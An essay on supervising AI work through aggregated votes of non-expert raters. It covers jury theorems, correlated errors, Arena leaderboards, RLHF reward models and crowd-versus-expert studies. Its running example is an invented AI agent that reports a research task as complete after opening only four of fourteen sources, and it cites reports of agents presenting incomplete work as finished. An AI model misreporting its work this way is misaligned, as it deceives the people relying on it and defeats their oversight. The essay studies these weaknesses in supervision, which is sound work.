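# Aggregated Lay Judgment as Supervision for AI on Open-Ended Tasks

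## What it means to supervise AI by lay vote

Supervision by aggregated lay judgment means asking many people with no training in a field to rate an AI system's work in that field, combining their ratings into one verdict, and acting on it. People use it mostly when a request is open-ended ("write a useful report", "make this site better") and has no answer key. It costs little compared with hiring specialists. AI companies now use these verdicts to compare models, to help decide which ones to release, and to train new ones.

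Take a small invented case. A parents' association wants air purifiers for a school. It gives an AI agent (a model that can search the web, run programs and write files on its own) the instruction "research the options and write a clear recommendation". An hour later the agent returns six pages: a table of five devices, fourteen links, a paragraph on running costs and a firm recommendation for one device. The association shows the report to twenty parents and asks each of them whether the job is done. Sixteen say yes. None of the twenty works on air quality, so all of them are lay raters here, and a ventilation engineer would be an expert rater. (Hand the same engineer a report on pensions and the engineer is a lay rater too.)

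Now suppose that the agent opened only four of its fourteen links, and that the device it recommends gives off ozone, which irritates the lungs. The measurements are on one of the ten pages it never opened. The report is clear and contains a recommendation, but the agent didn't do most of the research. This is a false success, in which the agent reports that it has finished a job when it hasn't. The example is invented, but Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from an AI safety organisation, describes systems that stop early and claim to have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

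### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

The value of the sixteen votes depends on the kind of task the agent had. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an output meets them. The paper's examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. When a task is fuzzy, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. Examples of fuzzy tasks in the paper include identifying objects in an image and working out the implications of a research paper.

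A task can be fuzzy and still easy to supervise. Nobody can write down a complete rule for what counts as a bus, yet almost anybody can see whether a photograph contains one. Bowkis and colleagues use a separate term, "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", for those on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Expert training does not always prevent such flaws. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

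Counting votes tends to cancel out raters' unrelated mistakes, but not the systematic ones they share. For example, if all twenty raters trust a long list of links because it looks like research, adding up their votes won't correct the mistake.

Judging the purifier report involves all these sorts of task. Checking that the table lists a price for each device is crisp. Judging whether the prose is readable is fuzzy, but parents can do it well. Deciding whether the evidence supports the recommendation is hard for the parents and perhaps an afternoon's work for the engineer. But the parents voted only on the report as a whole, so a result of sixteen out of twenty doesn't show which of these questions they were answering.

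### Two kinds of vague goal

A goal can also be fuzzy because success partly consists in pleasing the intended audience, whose verdict then helps define success. If the association had wanted only a leaflet that parents would enjoy reading, typical parents could legitimately settle whether it succeeded, and no professor of design could overrule them. But whether the ozone level is safe is a matter of fact, and a majority can be wrong about it even if all twenty voters agree. A majority can also be wrong about whether a linked page contains the information cited to it.

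Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters might play when a developer trains a model on human judgments. Raters may apply the developer's own preferences to cases the developer has no time to review, in which case the developer can overrule them at will. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. Or they may have limited authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public.

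The roles call for different raters and different checks. For evidence about facts, Coyne would choose people for their knowledge. For evidence about a community's views, any member of the community qualifies, provided that the sample represents it. Giving the vote authority also requires a random or representative sample, along with the developer's consent to be bound by the result. Agreement among raters is a sensible check when they are all judging the same fact, but a poor one when the aim is to record how people differ. If the parents split twelve to eight on whether the device emits ozone, either eight or twelve of them are mistaken, whereas the same split on whether the report is clear shows that a good part of the audience struggled.

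Real requests are rarely so easy to sort. Even clarity is partly a question of fact, since a reader can find a page perfectly clear and still come away with the wrong idea. Raters also seldom know which role they have. Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to its raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left open whether they should apply company policy, their own sense of the words or the community's. Raters will choose differently, which Coyne suspects is part of why they so often disagree. Coyne proposes breaking the judgment into separate dimensions and deciding what the raters are there to do for each one. For the purifiers, that would mean asking parents whether they could follow the report and asking somebody else about the ozone.

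### From single votes to a training signal

A vote can take two basic forms. In a pass/fail rating, the rater sees one piece of work and accepts or rejects it, as the parents did. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. Developers rely heavily on comparisons because a large and varied crowd is hard to hold to one grading standard, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*. One person may give an answer 7 out of 10 and another may give it 4, but both can say which of two answers they prefer.

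Comparisons have to become scores before anyone can rank many systems, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each system a single strength score *s* and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

If two systems have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning a vote. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring system's chance to about 73%, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. In practice, the votes are known, and a computer looks for the scores that make those votes most probable. If A beats B in 15 of 20 votes, the best estimate of the gap is the natural logarithm of 15/5, about 1.1. If B also beats C in 15 of 20, the gap between A and C is about 2.2, and the model predicts that A would beat C nine times in ten, even though nobody has compared the two. A limited number of votes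 can therefore rank dozens of systems. Such predictions can fail, however, because people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern.

The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves them unchanged, and no point on the scale means "good enough". Lambert makes the same point about single comparisons in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. If the twenty parents compare two purifier reports, each written from four opened links, one will win even if neither is good enough.

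The largest public example of supervision by lay vote is Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, then became a company, and took the name Arena in January 2026. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer, the visitor votes for one, and the site then reveals the models' names. Visitors who can't choose may press "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes by January 2024. By June 2026 Arena had more than 82 million votes and over 10 million users a month. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the voters range from students and enthusiasts to researchers and developers, so "lay" describes many of them on many of their questions, but not every voter on every question.

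The twenty parents all judged the same report, whereas each contest on Arena normally gets one vote, from the person who typed the request. Arena combines these votes across millions of different requests, which can show which model people tend to prefer, but not whether others would agree with the vote on any single answer.

The most visible use of the scores is the leaderboard, which shows each model's score with a margin of error. In Chiang and colleagues' method, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire margin lies above its own, so models with overlapping margins can share a rank. Arena can also adjust the scores for style.

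Developers also use lay votes, less visibly, to decide which models to release. They put unreleased models on Arena's site under codenames, and Arena tells visitors that their votes can influence "which models move forward". In 2025 LMArena stated that users' preferences had already changed how companies train models and which ones they release. Arena sells evaluations to those companies, so it has a reason to stress its influence. Still, it had run more than 300 pre-release tests by April 2025, and companies would be unlikely to run so many if the results made no difference to them.

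Lay votes have their widest effect when developers use them to train models. Coyne describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. First, raters rank outputs. Second, where several people have judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments. Third, the developer uses the results to build a reward model, which learns to predict the raters' choices and can score any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model to produce more of what the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the standard reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but scores one answer to one request instead of a whole system. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the preferences directly. After training, human votes can shape an output without anyone looking at it. Bowkis and colleagues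 argue that the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Arena trained a reward model on millions of pairwise votes and uses its predictions in place of human votes when a new model appears. In a test on models released after the training data ended in April 2026, the reward model's ranking correlated with the ranking from live votes at above 0.98. This correlation measures agreement with voters, so if voters share a blind spot, a reward model that matches them this closely has probably learned it too.

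Lay voters do not seem to reward factual accuracy reliably. In July 2026 Arena reported an audit of more than two million factual claims from its contests, in which AI search agents checked each claim against the web. Across models, scores for factual accuracy were only weakly related to scores for human preference, and Arena called the two "largely orthogonal". A long answer full of facts can look thorough and win the vote despite containing errors. The audit compared models, so it doesn't show how often a voter picked the less accurate of two answers, and the checkers were AI systems. But the result is what we would expect if most voters don't check facts, which is slow work. *Search Arena* (Miroyan et al., 2026) found that the number of citations influenced users' preferences even when the cited content did not directly support the claims. Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives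 factual accuracy a weight of 25%.

Arena has moved away from comparisons for agents. A user gives a long task to one agent, and Arena records the user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" as the outcome. In one week of 2026 it logged 160,480 such tasks, of which 10.8% were research and lookup, the category that would include the purifier request. Unlike a comparison, a pass/fail click lets the user reject the work outright, but the result depends entirely on what that one user happened to notice. Arena reports that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, and by November 2026 it had a separate index tracking this "deceptive completion" alongside the one that counts approvals.

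### Two errors and three yardsticks

A rater who accepts or rejects work can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is judging failed or incomplete work to be good or complete, as the sixteen parents did. False alarm is judging sound work to be defective. Adding the two together can hide which group of raters is more useful. If 10 of 100 reports are defective, a crowd that approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches no defects. A second crowd that catches 6 of the 10 defective reports and wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 sound ones is right only 87% of the time, but is far more useful for most purposes. Reducing one kind of error can also increase the other. Requiring eighteen approvals out of twenty instead of eleven lowers false acceptances but raises false alarms. Which error is worse depends on the use. In training, a false acceptance rewards the model for the behaviour that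 failed.

To count either error, a researcher needs some way of knowing which work was sound, and there are broadly three.

The most common standard for checking lay votes is expert judgment. It suits tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge and hard for everyone else, and Bowkis and colleagues recommend such tasks for experiments on helping non-experts to supervise. If an engineer reads the purifier report and finds the ozone problem, the sixteen approvals count as errors. But experts disagree with one another on fuzzy tasks, so a lay rater may be marked wrong just for agreeing with an engineer who wasn't consulted. On the hardest tasks, experts can all make the same mistake, as physicists did with the aether. And when the goal is to please an audience, an expert's dislike of something the audience likes doesn't show that the lay raters were wrong.

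Another approach is to plant the defects. A researcher takes a sound report, changes the ozone figure or deletes a section, mixes the damaged copies with intact ones and counts how many defects the raters catch. This requires no agreement on what good work is, because the researcher knows where the defects are. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a version in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a body of research papers and another team looks for them. But planted errors tend to be ones a person would think of, and agents make stranger ones. Their example is an agent that writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The scoring also fails when an "intact" report already contained a real error, because a rater who spots it is marked as raising a false alarm.

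The remaining yardstick is what happens later, such as the air quality measured after the school installs the purifiers. For research tasks, Bowkis and colleagues propose using problems that scientists solved after the agent's training data ended, so that the answer is known but the agent hasn't seen it. Of the three yardsticks, outcomes are the hardest to dispute, but often also the hardest to obtain. They depend partly on luck, since a careless recommendation may turn out fine. They mostly cover work that somebody accepted. If the parents reject a good report, the school doesn't buy the purifiers and nobody learns that the parents were wrong. Outcomes can also come too late to be useful. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between how direct such feedback is and how safe it is to collect. For example, the most direct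 test of a purifier that may give off ozone is to run it in an occupied classroom, which could expose the children to the gas.

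## What majority voting does to individual accuracy

Twenty parents seem more reliable than one because their separate mistakes should cancel out. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when that happens. His jury theorem derives the accuracy of a group's majority vote on a yes-or-no question from the accuracy of a single voter. People usually cite it to support group judgment, but it can be an equally strong argument against it.

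### The jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem's two assumptions in modern form. Voters must be independent, meaning that learning that one was right gives no clue whether the others were. Every voter must also have the same chance *p* of being right, with *p* above one half. If both assumptions hold, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer than a smaller one, and the chance of error approaches zero as the group grows.

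For an odd number *n* of raters, the formula is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here *k* is the number of raters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters from *n*. Take three raters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. So the majority is right 64.8% of the time, a modest gain over 60%. With 11 such raters, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

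If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the formula gives the majority an accuracy of about 25% with 11 raters and 2% with 101. Adding two raters to an odd-sized group changes the verdict only if the two sides were one vote apart and both new raters join the losing side. These changes correct wrong verdicts and overturn right ones in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*. That means three corrections for every two new errors at 60% accuracy, but only two for every three at 40%, so each additional pair of 40% raters makes the majority less accurate.

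How much weight the school should give its sixteen approvals depends on how accurate the parents are. Suppose the parents judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, whether the report is sound or defective. A result of sixteen to four is then about 130 times as likely for a sound report as for a defective one (1.5 to the power of 12, the margin of votes). If each parent is right 40% of the time, the same result is about 130 times as likely for a defective report as for a sound one. The parents' association can't tell from the tally whether the parents are right 60% or 40% of the time.

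Crowds also need to be very large when raters are barely better than chance. If each rater is right 51% of the time, a majority vote of 101 raters is right only about 58% of the time, and reaching 95% takes roughly 6,800 raters.

Jury theorems assume that there is a right answer, fixed before anyone votes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their controversial philosophical premise. They therefore do not apply to votes that only record what an audience likes.

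The assumption of equal accuracy matters too. Suppose a ventilation engineer who is right 80% of the time votes with two parents who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right only 74% of the time, because the parents can outvote the engineer. It would take 17 independent lay raters with the parents' accuracy to match the engineer, though they may still be cheaper. A developer who adds lay votes to expert ones and counts them equally can end up with a worse verdict than the experts would have given alone.

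### Why average accuracy misleads

The parents' accuracy will also vary from one question to the next. Suppose they are 75% accurate on four fifths of the items they judge and 25% accurate on the remaining fifth, where something about the work misleads them. Their average accuracy is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%. A majority of 101 would be right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second, so it would be right on about 80% of the items overall. Condorcet's formula would give nearly 100% if applied to the 65% average.

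| Raters | 60% accurate on every item | 40% on every item | 65% on every item | 75% on four fifths of items, 25% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 72% | 71% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 85% | 78% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 99.9% | 80% |

The last two columns start from the same average accuracy. They hardly differ at three raters but are twenty points apart at 101, so a small pilot study might not reveal which of them applies.

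Voting here removes the noise in individual judgments but reinforces the error that most raters share. A randomly chosen rater gets a misleading item right one time in four, whereas a large majority almost never does. The size of the majority doesn't show which items are misleading, because about three quarters of raters choose the right answer on an ordinary item and about the same share choose the wrong answer on a misleading one. Discarding close votes therefore won't remove the misleading items.

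For supervising AI, the worrying case is the one in which the misleading items are the defective ones. Say that lay raters approve 90% of sound reports but also 60% of defective ones, and that four reports in five are sound. One rater is right 80% of the time. A majority of 11 is right about 85% of the time, which looks like progress. But a majority of 101 is back at 80%: it raises practically no false alarms and approves 98% of the defective reports. Adding ninety raters has made the crowd worse at the job for which the developer wanted it. (A rule that demanded 75% approval would do much better here, but whoever set it would have to know those two approval rates.)

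Philosophers have tried to repair the theorem to allow for this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it's hard to describe a realistic problem in a way that makes the independence and accuracy assumptions plausible together. Voters who see the same evidence aren't independent overall, but they can be independent once we hold that evidence fixed. If all the parents see the same misleading report, for example, the remaining differences between their votes may well be random. The independence assumption therefore becomes plausible within a single set of circumstances. But the accuracy assumption then has to hold in every set of circumstances, including the misleading ones, where it fails almost by definition.

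In 2013, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proposed a weaker set of assumptions. They kept independence given the circumstances, but required only that voters' accuracy tend to exceed one half. An accuracy of 75%, for example, must occur at least as often as one of 25%, and the same must hold for every other pair of values equally far above and below one half. Larger groups are then still more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. In the 75%-and-25% example, that limit is 80%. The 90%-and-60% example doesn't meet the requirement, because raters are 40% accurate on defective reports and there are no items on which they are 60% accurate to balance this, so 11 raters could be more accurate than 101.

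I find this version much more useful than Condorcet's for thinking about votes on AI work, because it focuses on the share of items on which voters are more likely to be right than wrong, rather than on the number of voters.

### How many raters a crowd is worth

Keeping raters apart doesn't make their votes independent. Parents who vote in secret without talking to one another have still read the same six pages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several kinds of common cause that make votes correlated: shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. The correlation is usually positive, so if one rater is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

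A short calculation shows how much this costs. Suppose that each of *n* raters gives a numerical estimate, that their errors average zero over many items and have the same variance *v*, and that the errors of any two raters have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

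For *m* fully independent raters, the variance would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With *r* = 0.1, a crowd of 20 counts as about 7 independent raters, 100 as about 9, and 1,000 as 9.9. No crowd exceeds 10, because the formula approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows. The result goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which remarks that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) also calls it surprising how little an extra correlated expert usually adds.

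If anything, the formula overstates the accuracy of crowds, because it assumes that errors average zero and so leaves out any bias that pushes every rater the same way on every item. If all the parents overrate every report by one point out of ten, their average will also be one point too high, no matter how many parents there are.

The formula also describes averages of estimates, not majority votes. The mixed-difficulty example shows how well it applies to votes. Raters in that example are independent on any given item, but their successes correlate across the whole set because they find the same items misleading. The correlation is the variance of their accuracy across items (0.04) divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong vote (0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275), or about 0.18. This limits the effective number of independent raters to 5.7. With 65% individual accuracy, a majority vote would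 be right 76% of the time with five independent raters and 80% with seven, so the formula comes close to the true ceiling of 80%.

But the effective number can also be far off. Suppose instead that raters are 85% accurate on half the items and 45% accurate on the other half. The average is again 65% and the correlation is again 0.18, but a very large majority is right on only half of the items, compared with 65% for a single rater. For votes, the effective number is a good warning against trusting a crowd because it is large, but it doesn't show whether the majority favors the right answer.

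Correlation between voters doesn't always limit how accurate a majority vote can become. In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2016) credits Krishna Ladha with showing in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups still holds if the average correlation between voters is small enough. Pivato's more general result requires the average correlation to become small as the population grows. That can happen if people influence only a few acquaintances each, since most pairs of voters in a big population then have little to do with each other. It's much harder to see how it could happen when every new rater reads the same report. A result that Pivato attributes to Dietrich and List is more relevant to that case: if all the voters draw on a small set of unreliable sources, even a huge population is no more reliable than those sources.

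One could try to give raters different evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. This may be the only kind of case where a large enough group could become infallible. But each test must be more likely to point to the truth than away from it. If each parent opened one of the links and one of the ten unopened pages held the ozone measurements, only one or two parents would find the problem, and the rest would outvote them.

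### Correlations in practice

Economic forecasters provide some of the best data on how large *r* is for real judges, because statisticians eventually publish the actual figures. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1968 to 2023 from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has had about 40 participants since 1990. They drew random groups of 1 to 20 forecasters, averaged each group's forecasts and measured the squared error. Averaging more forecasters cut the squared error to about 80% of a single forecaster's for growth and about 60% for inflation, and most of the improvement came from the first five.

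Diebold and colleagues found that a model with the same correlation *r* between every pair of forecasters fitted these curves almost perfectly. In that model, the error levels off at a fraction *r* of its starting value, so the plateaus imply correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.6. By the formula above, the panel is equivalent to fewer than two independent forecasters. But part of the shared error comes from events nobody could have foreseen. Raters who judge a finished report don't have to predict such events, so their errors may well correlate less.

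Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected correlations between experts' judgments in other fields. In one study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Good judges agree partly because they are all tracking the truth, so these figures can't simply go into the formula as correlations between errors.

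Broomell and Budescu's model of why judges agree is more useful here. In it, each judge forms an opinion by weighing a set of cues, with some random error. Judges agree more when they give the cues similar weights, and less when their random errors are larger. But the correlation between the cues turned out to be central, because judges who weigh the cues quite differently will still reach the same verdict if the cues all point the same way.

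An AI-written report can easily put its readers in that position. The purifier report is long, clearly laid out, full of links and confident in tone. One parent may care most about the links and another about the clarity, but both will approve. If the model applies here, recruiting parents with more varied tastes would do little to make their errors more independent. They would need a cue that isn't correlated with the others, such as the contents of a linked page they haven't opened.

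### A crowd of football bettors

Raters can share a mistake even when they know the subject, have money at stake and get regular feedback. *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) tested this with American football fans, who wagered more than $20,000 on professional games over a full season.

The fans bet against point spreads, which handicap the stronger team. In an example from the blog Data Colada, the New England Patriots were favoured over the Pittsburgh Steelers by 6.5 points, so a bet on the Patriots would win only if they won by more than that. Oddsmakers try to set the spread so that each side of the bet has a 50% chance of winning. Simmons and colleagues used spreads that put the favourites at a disadvantage, so the underdog was generally the better bet.

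The crowd still bet on the favourites more often, even when the bettors knew that the spreads were tilted against the favourites. A likely explanation is that people can easily sense which team is better, but have much more trouble sensing whether it is better by enough to beat the spread. A larger crowd with the same intuition would only have backed the favourites more reliably.

The fans' bias grew over the season despite their losses. Simmons and colleagues connect this with the way people explain success and failure, which reinforced the fans' reliance on intuition. This suggests that lay raters may not correct themselves with practice, particularly as raters of AI work often never find out whether they were right.

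But the bias disappeared and predictions became more accurate when the crowd estimated the point difference instead of choosing a side of the spread. So the shared error depended on the question as well as on the people. "Is the job done?" may be a bad question in the same way, if it leads parents to judge whether the report looks finished. Still, a different question helped the football fans use knowledge they already had, while the parents would not know about the ozone however the question was worded.

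### When raters see each other's answers

The raters considered so far share evidence and intuitions but do not influence one another. In many real crowds, people see each other's opinions, and two well-known experiments seem to conflict on whether that does harm.

For *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a given year. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw no one else's answers, some saw the average and some saw every estimate. Seeing other answers made their estimates more similar and the students more confident, but it didn't make the group as a whole more accurate. Anyone who consulted such a group might mistake the narrow range of answers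 for a sign of knowledge.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) replied in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that the effect depends on who influences whom. They put 1,360 people into online groups of 40 and had them make numerical estimates, then revise them twice. In some groups, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of those contacts' answers. The estimates in these groups converged, as in Zurich, but their average also moved closer to the truth, because people who started out more accurate tended to revise less and so pulled the others towards them. In other groups, everyone could see one central person's answers. These groups drifted towards that person's opinion, and improved only if that meant moving towards the truth.

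The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, contact reduced the variety of opinion, and its effect on accuracy depended on whether the better-informed people stuck to their views and had a fair share of influence. Both studies used numerical estimates, where a small shift by many people moves the average. In a yes-or-no vote, a parent who becomes slightly less sure about the report still counts as a full approval.

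Discussion could therefore help or hurt votes on AI work. One parent who knows about ozone could change nineteen other votes, whereas in a secret ballot that parent would be outvoted. But a confident parent who admires the fourteen links could be just as persuasive. Discussion is hardly an issue on Arena, where visitors vote alone on their own requests. Any errors its voters share must come mostly from how the answers look and from the voters' existing habits of judgment.

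The theory leaves two questions that only evidence can settle. The first is which items lay raters judge correctly more often than not. The answer may differ for a missing section, a false citation and a dangerous recommendation, since people notice some kinds of failure far more readily than others. The second is whether raters' errors correlate because of the evidence they share, the features of the work that draw their attention, or the question they have to answer.

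## Where crowds of non-experts have matched experts on human and machine work

Researchers first compared paid crowds with experts on very small judgments. Training language software takes huge numbers of labelled examples, so around 2008 research groups began buying labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anonymous workers do short tasks for a few cents each. On several kinds of label, a handful of these workers did as well as a trained annotator. When researchers then asked workers harder questions, such as whether a summary or a story was good, they did much worse.

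### Four workers for one expert

The idea that a few non-experts can replace an expert owes much to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* by Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008). They paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels across five tasks, with ten workers labeling each item, and compared the results with expert labels.

In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions, and from −100 to 100 for how positive or negative they were. A single worker's scores had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts' scores. Averaging four workers' scores raised this to 0.61, and averaging ten workers' scores raised it to 0.69. A single expert's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the other experts' scores, so the average of four workers' scores was about as good as one expert's scores.

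The figure of four workers is an average across emotions. Two workers were enough to match one expert on anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and even ten fell short on fear. One expert can also be an easy standard to match. For anger, a single expert's scores correlated at only 0.46 with the other experts' scores, and an average of several people, expert or not, will often beat one judge that noisy. The average of four experts would presumably have beaten that of the four workers.

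Other tasks had clearer right answers. When workers read a passage and chose which of two events had happened first, the vote of ten workers matched the expert label 94% of the time. Their vote on whether one sentence followed from another was right 89.7% of the time, slightly below the 91% to 96% agreement among experts. Workers also read 177 paragraphs containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, the US president or another country's president. Their vote differed from the expert label once, on a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The expert label was "head of a company", and nine of the ten workers correctly disagreed.

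Workers needed only what was on the screen and a knowledge of ordinary English to do these tasks. Snow and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural and easy to learn. Their results are good evidence about tasks of that kind, but we can infer little from them about work that takes an expert half an hour to judge.

In an early test of training on lay judgments, Snow and colleagues also built a simple program that predicted the emotions in a headline. They trained some versions on one expert's scores and others on workers' scores, using one per headline. The worker-trained versions did better on five of the seven scales. Snow and colleagues suspected this was because each expert had a consistent bias, whereas a set of worker scores came from several people whose biases partly cancelled out.

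For simple labels, language models are now an alternative to both crowds and experts. *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?* (Ferrazzo, 2025) cites several studies in which language models matched or beat crowd workers at labelling. Some crowd workers may also be passing their tasks to a language model, which would make their answers less independent than they appear.

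### Summaries and translations

Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, tried the same approach on a harder judgment. They used summaries from eight systems in a 2009 competition where, for each of 44 topics, programs condensed ten news articles into 100 words. Experts had already scored every summary from 1 to 10 for overall quality and language quality. Gillick and Liu paid two workers to score each summary on the same scales, plus one for content. The workers compared each summary with two written by experts, without seeing the ten articles.

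One of the eight systems was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article until it reached 100 words. Its summaries read well because a journalist had written the sentences, but they ignored the other nine articles. Experts and workers both ranked it first for language, but the experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, while the workers ranked it first there too.

Without the baseline, the workers' overall ranking of the other seven systems differs from the experts' in the position of only one system. Many of the gaps between systems were too small to be reliable, so the agreement may be partly luck. But the baseline looks like one of the misleading items that a majority vote gets wrong, because its good prose distracted the workers from its thin content.

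Individual workers' scores were also very noisy. Two workers who scored the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average. Differences between workers explained 44% of the variation in overall scores, while differences between the systems that wrote the summaries explained only 5%. The experts were also inconsistent. Some systems had submitted identical summaries, and an expert who scored the same text twice gave it the same score only about half the time. More workers would have reduced the noise, but Gillick and Liu doubted that they would reproduce the experts' ranking, because the workers seemed to confuse readability with content.

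Translation provides a larger test. For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) took ten translations of the same news texts, some by machines and some by people, from a 2020 translation competition. Three professional translators marked every error in each segment (roughly a sentence). A major error, such as a mistranslation, usually carried a penalty of five points, and a minor one carried a penalty of one. For each segment, one crowd worker and three other professionals also gave separate scores from 0 to 6.

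For translations from English into German, the crowd's average scores ranged from 4.85 for the worst version to 5.31 for the best, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The best human translation scored 0.2 points higher than the best machine translation with the crowd and 1.2 points higher with the professionals. For translations from Chinese into English, the crowd ranked a machine translation first and the two human translations second and seventh, while the professionals ranked both human translations above all the machine translations.

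Only one worker rated each segment, but each version's score averaged more than 1,400 ratings. Random error could reorder versions with nearly equal scores, but it can't easily explain why the crowd saw so little difference between human and machine translations. A more likely explanation is that the workers shared a tendency to accept any translation that read smoothly. Freitag and colleagues also suggest that crowds prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. One of the German versions was a free paraphrase by linguists. The professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, whereas the crowd ranked it fifth.

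Lack of training can't be the whole explanation. Researchers and translators produced the competition's own ranking of the German translations, and it also correlated only weakly with the ranking from marked errors. For Chinese, where crowd workers had compared each translation with an English reference translation instead of the Chinese original, the correlation was negative. Scoring a sentence as a whole seems to be a weaker method than finding its errors one by one, especially when the translations are good. But the professionals who gave scores from 0 to 6 mostly agreed with the error-markers about which systems were best, so expertise helped too.

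### Stories by people and by early language models

By 2020, researchers routinely asked a few workers to rate machine-written text. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers that had done this between 2018 and 2020. Three workers per item was the most common choice, and 14 papers didn't report the number of raters.

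They then tested the method on 200 story openings written by people and 200 written by GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model whose stories soon went off topic. Three workers and three English teachers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, enjoyment and relevance to the prompt. The test was whether they rated the human-written stories higher, since it was safe to assume that people wrote better stories than GPT-2.

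| Average relevance to the prompt, out of 5 | Human stories | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers who saw both kinds side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| English teachers, who rated the two kinds a week apart | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The range in the first row comes from running the same experiment on three different days with different workers. On the worst day, the workers rated the human stories no more relevant than GPT-2's. All three groups rated the grammar of the human and GPT-2 stories about equally, which was correct because GPT-2 could already write grammatical sentences.

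Part of the problem was carelessness. About 42% of ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story and its four questions, and one worker's median was 13 seconds. Workers also went faster on GPT-2's stories than on human ones, while teachers slowed down, from 70 seconds for a human story to 87 for one by GPT-2, because they were trying to work out what the author had meant.

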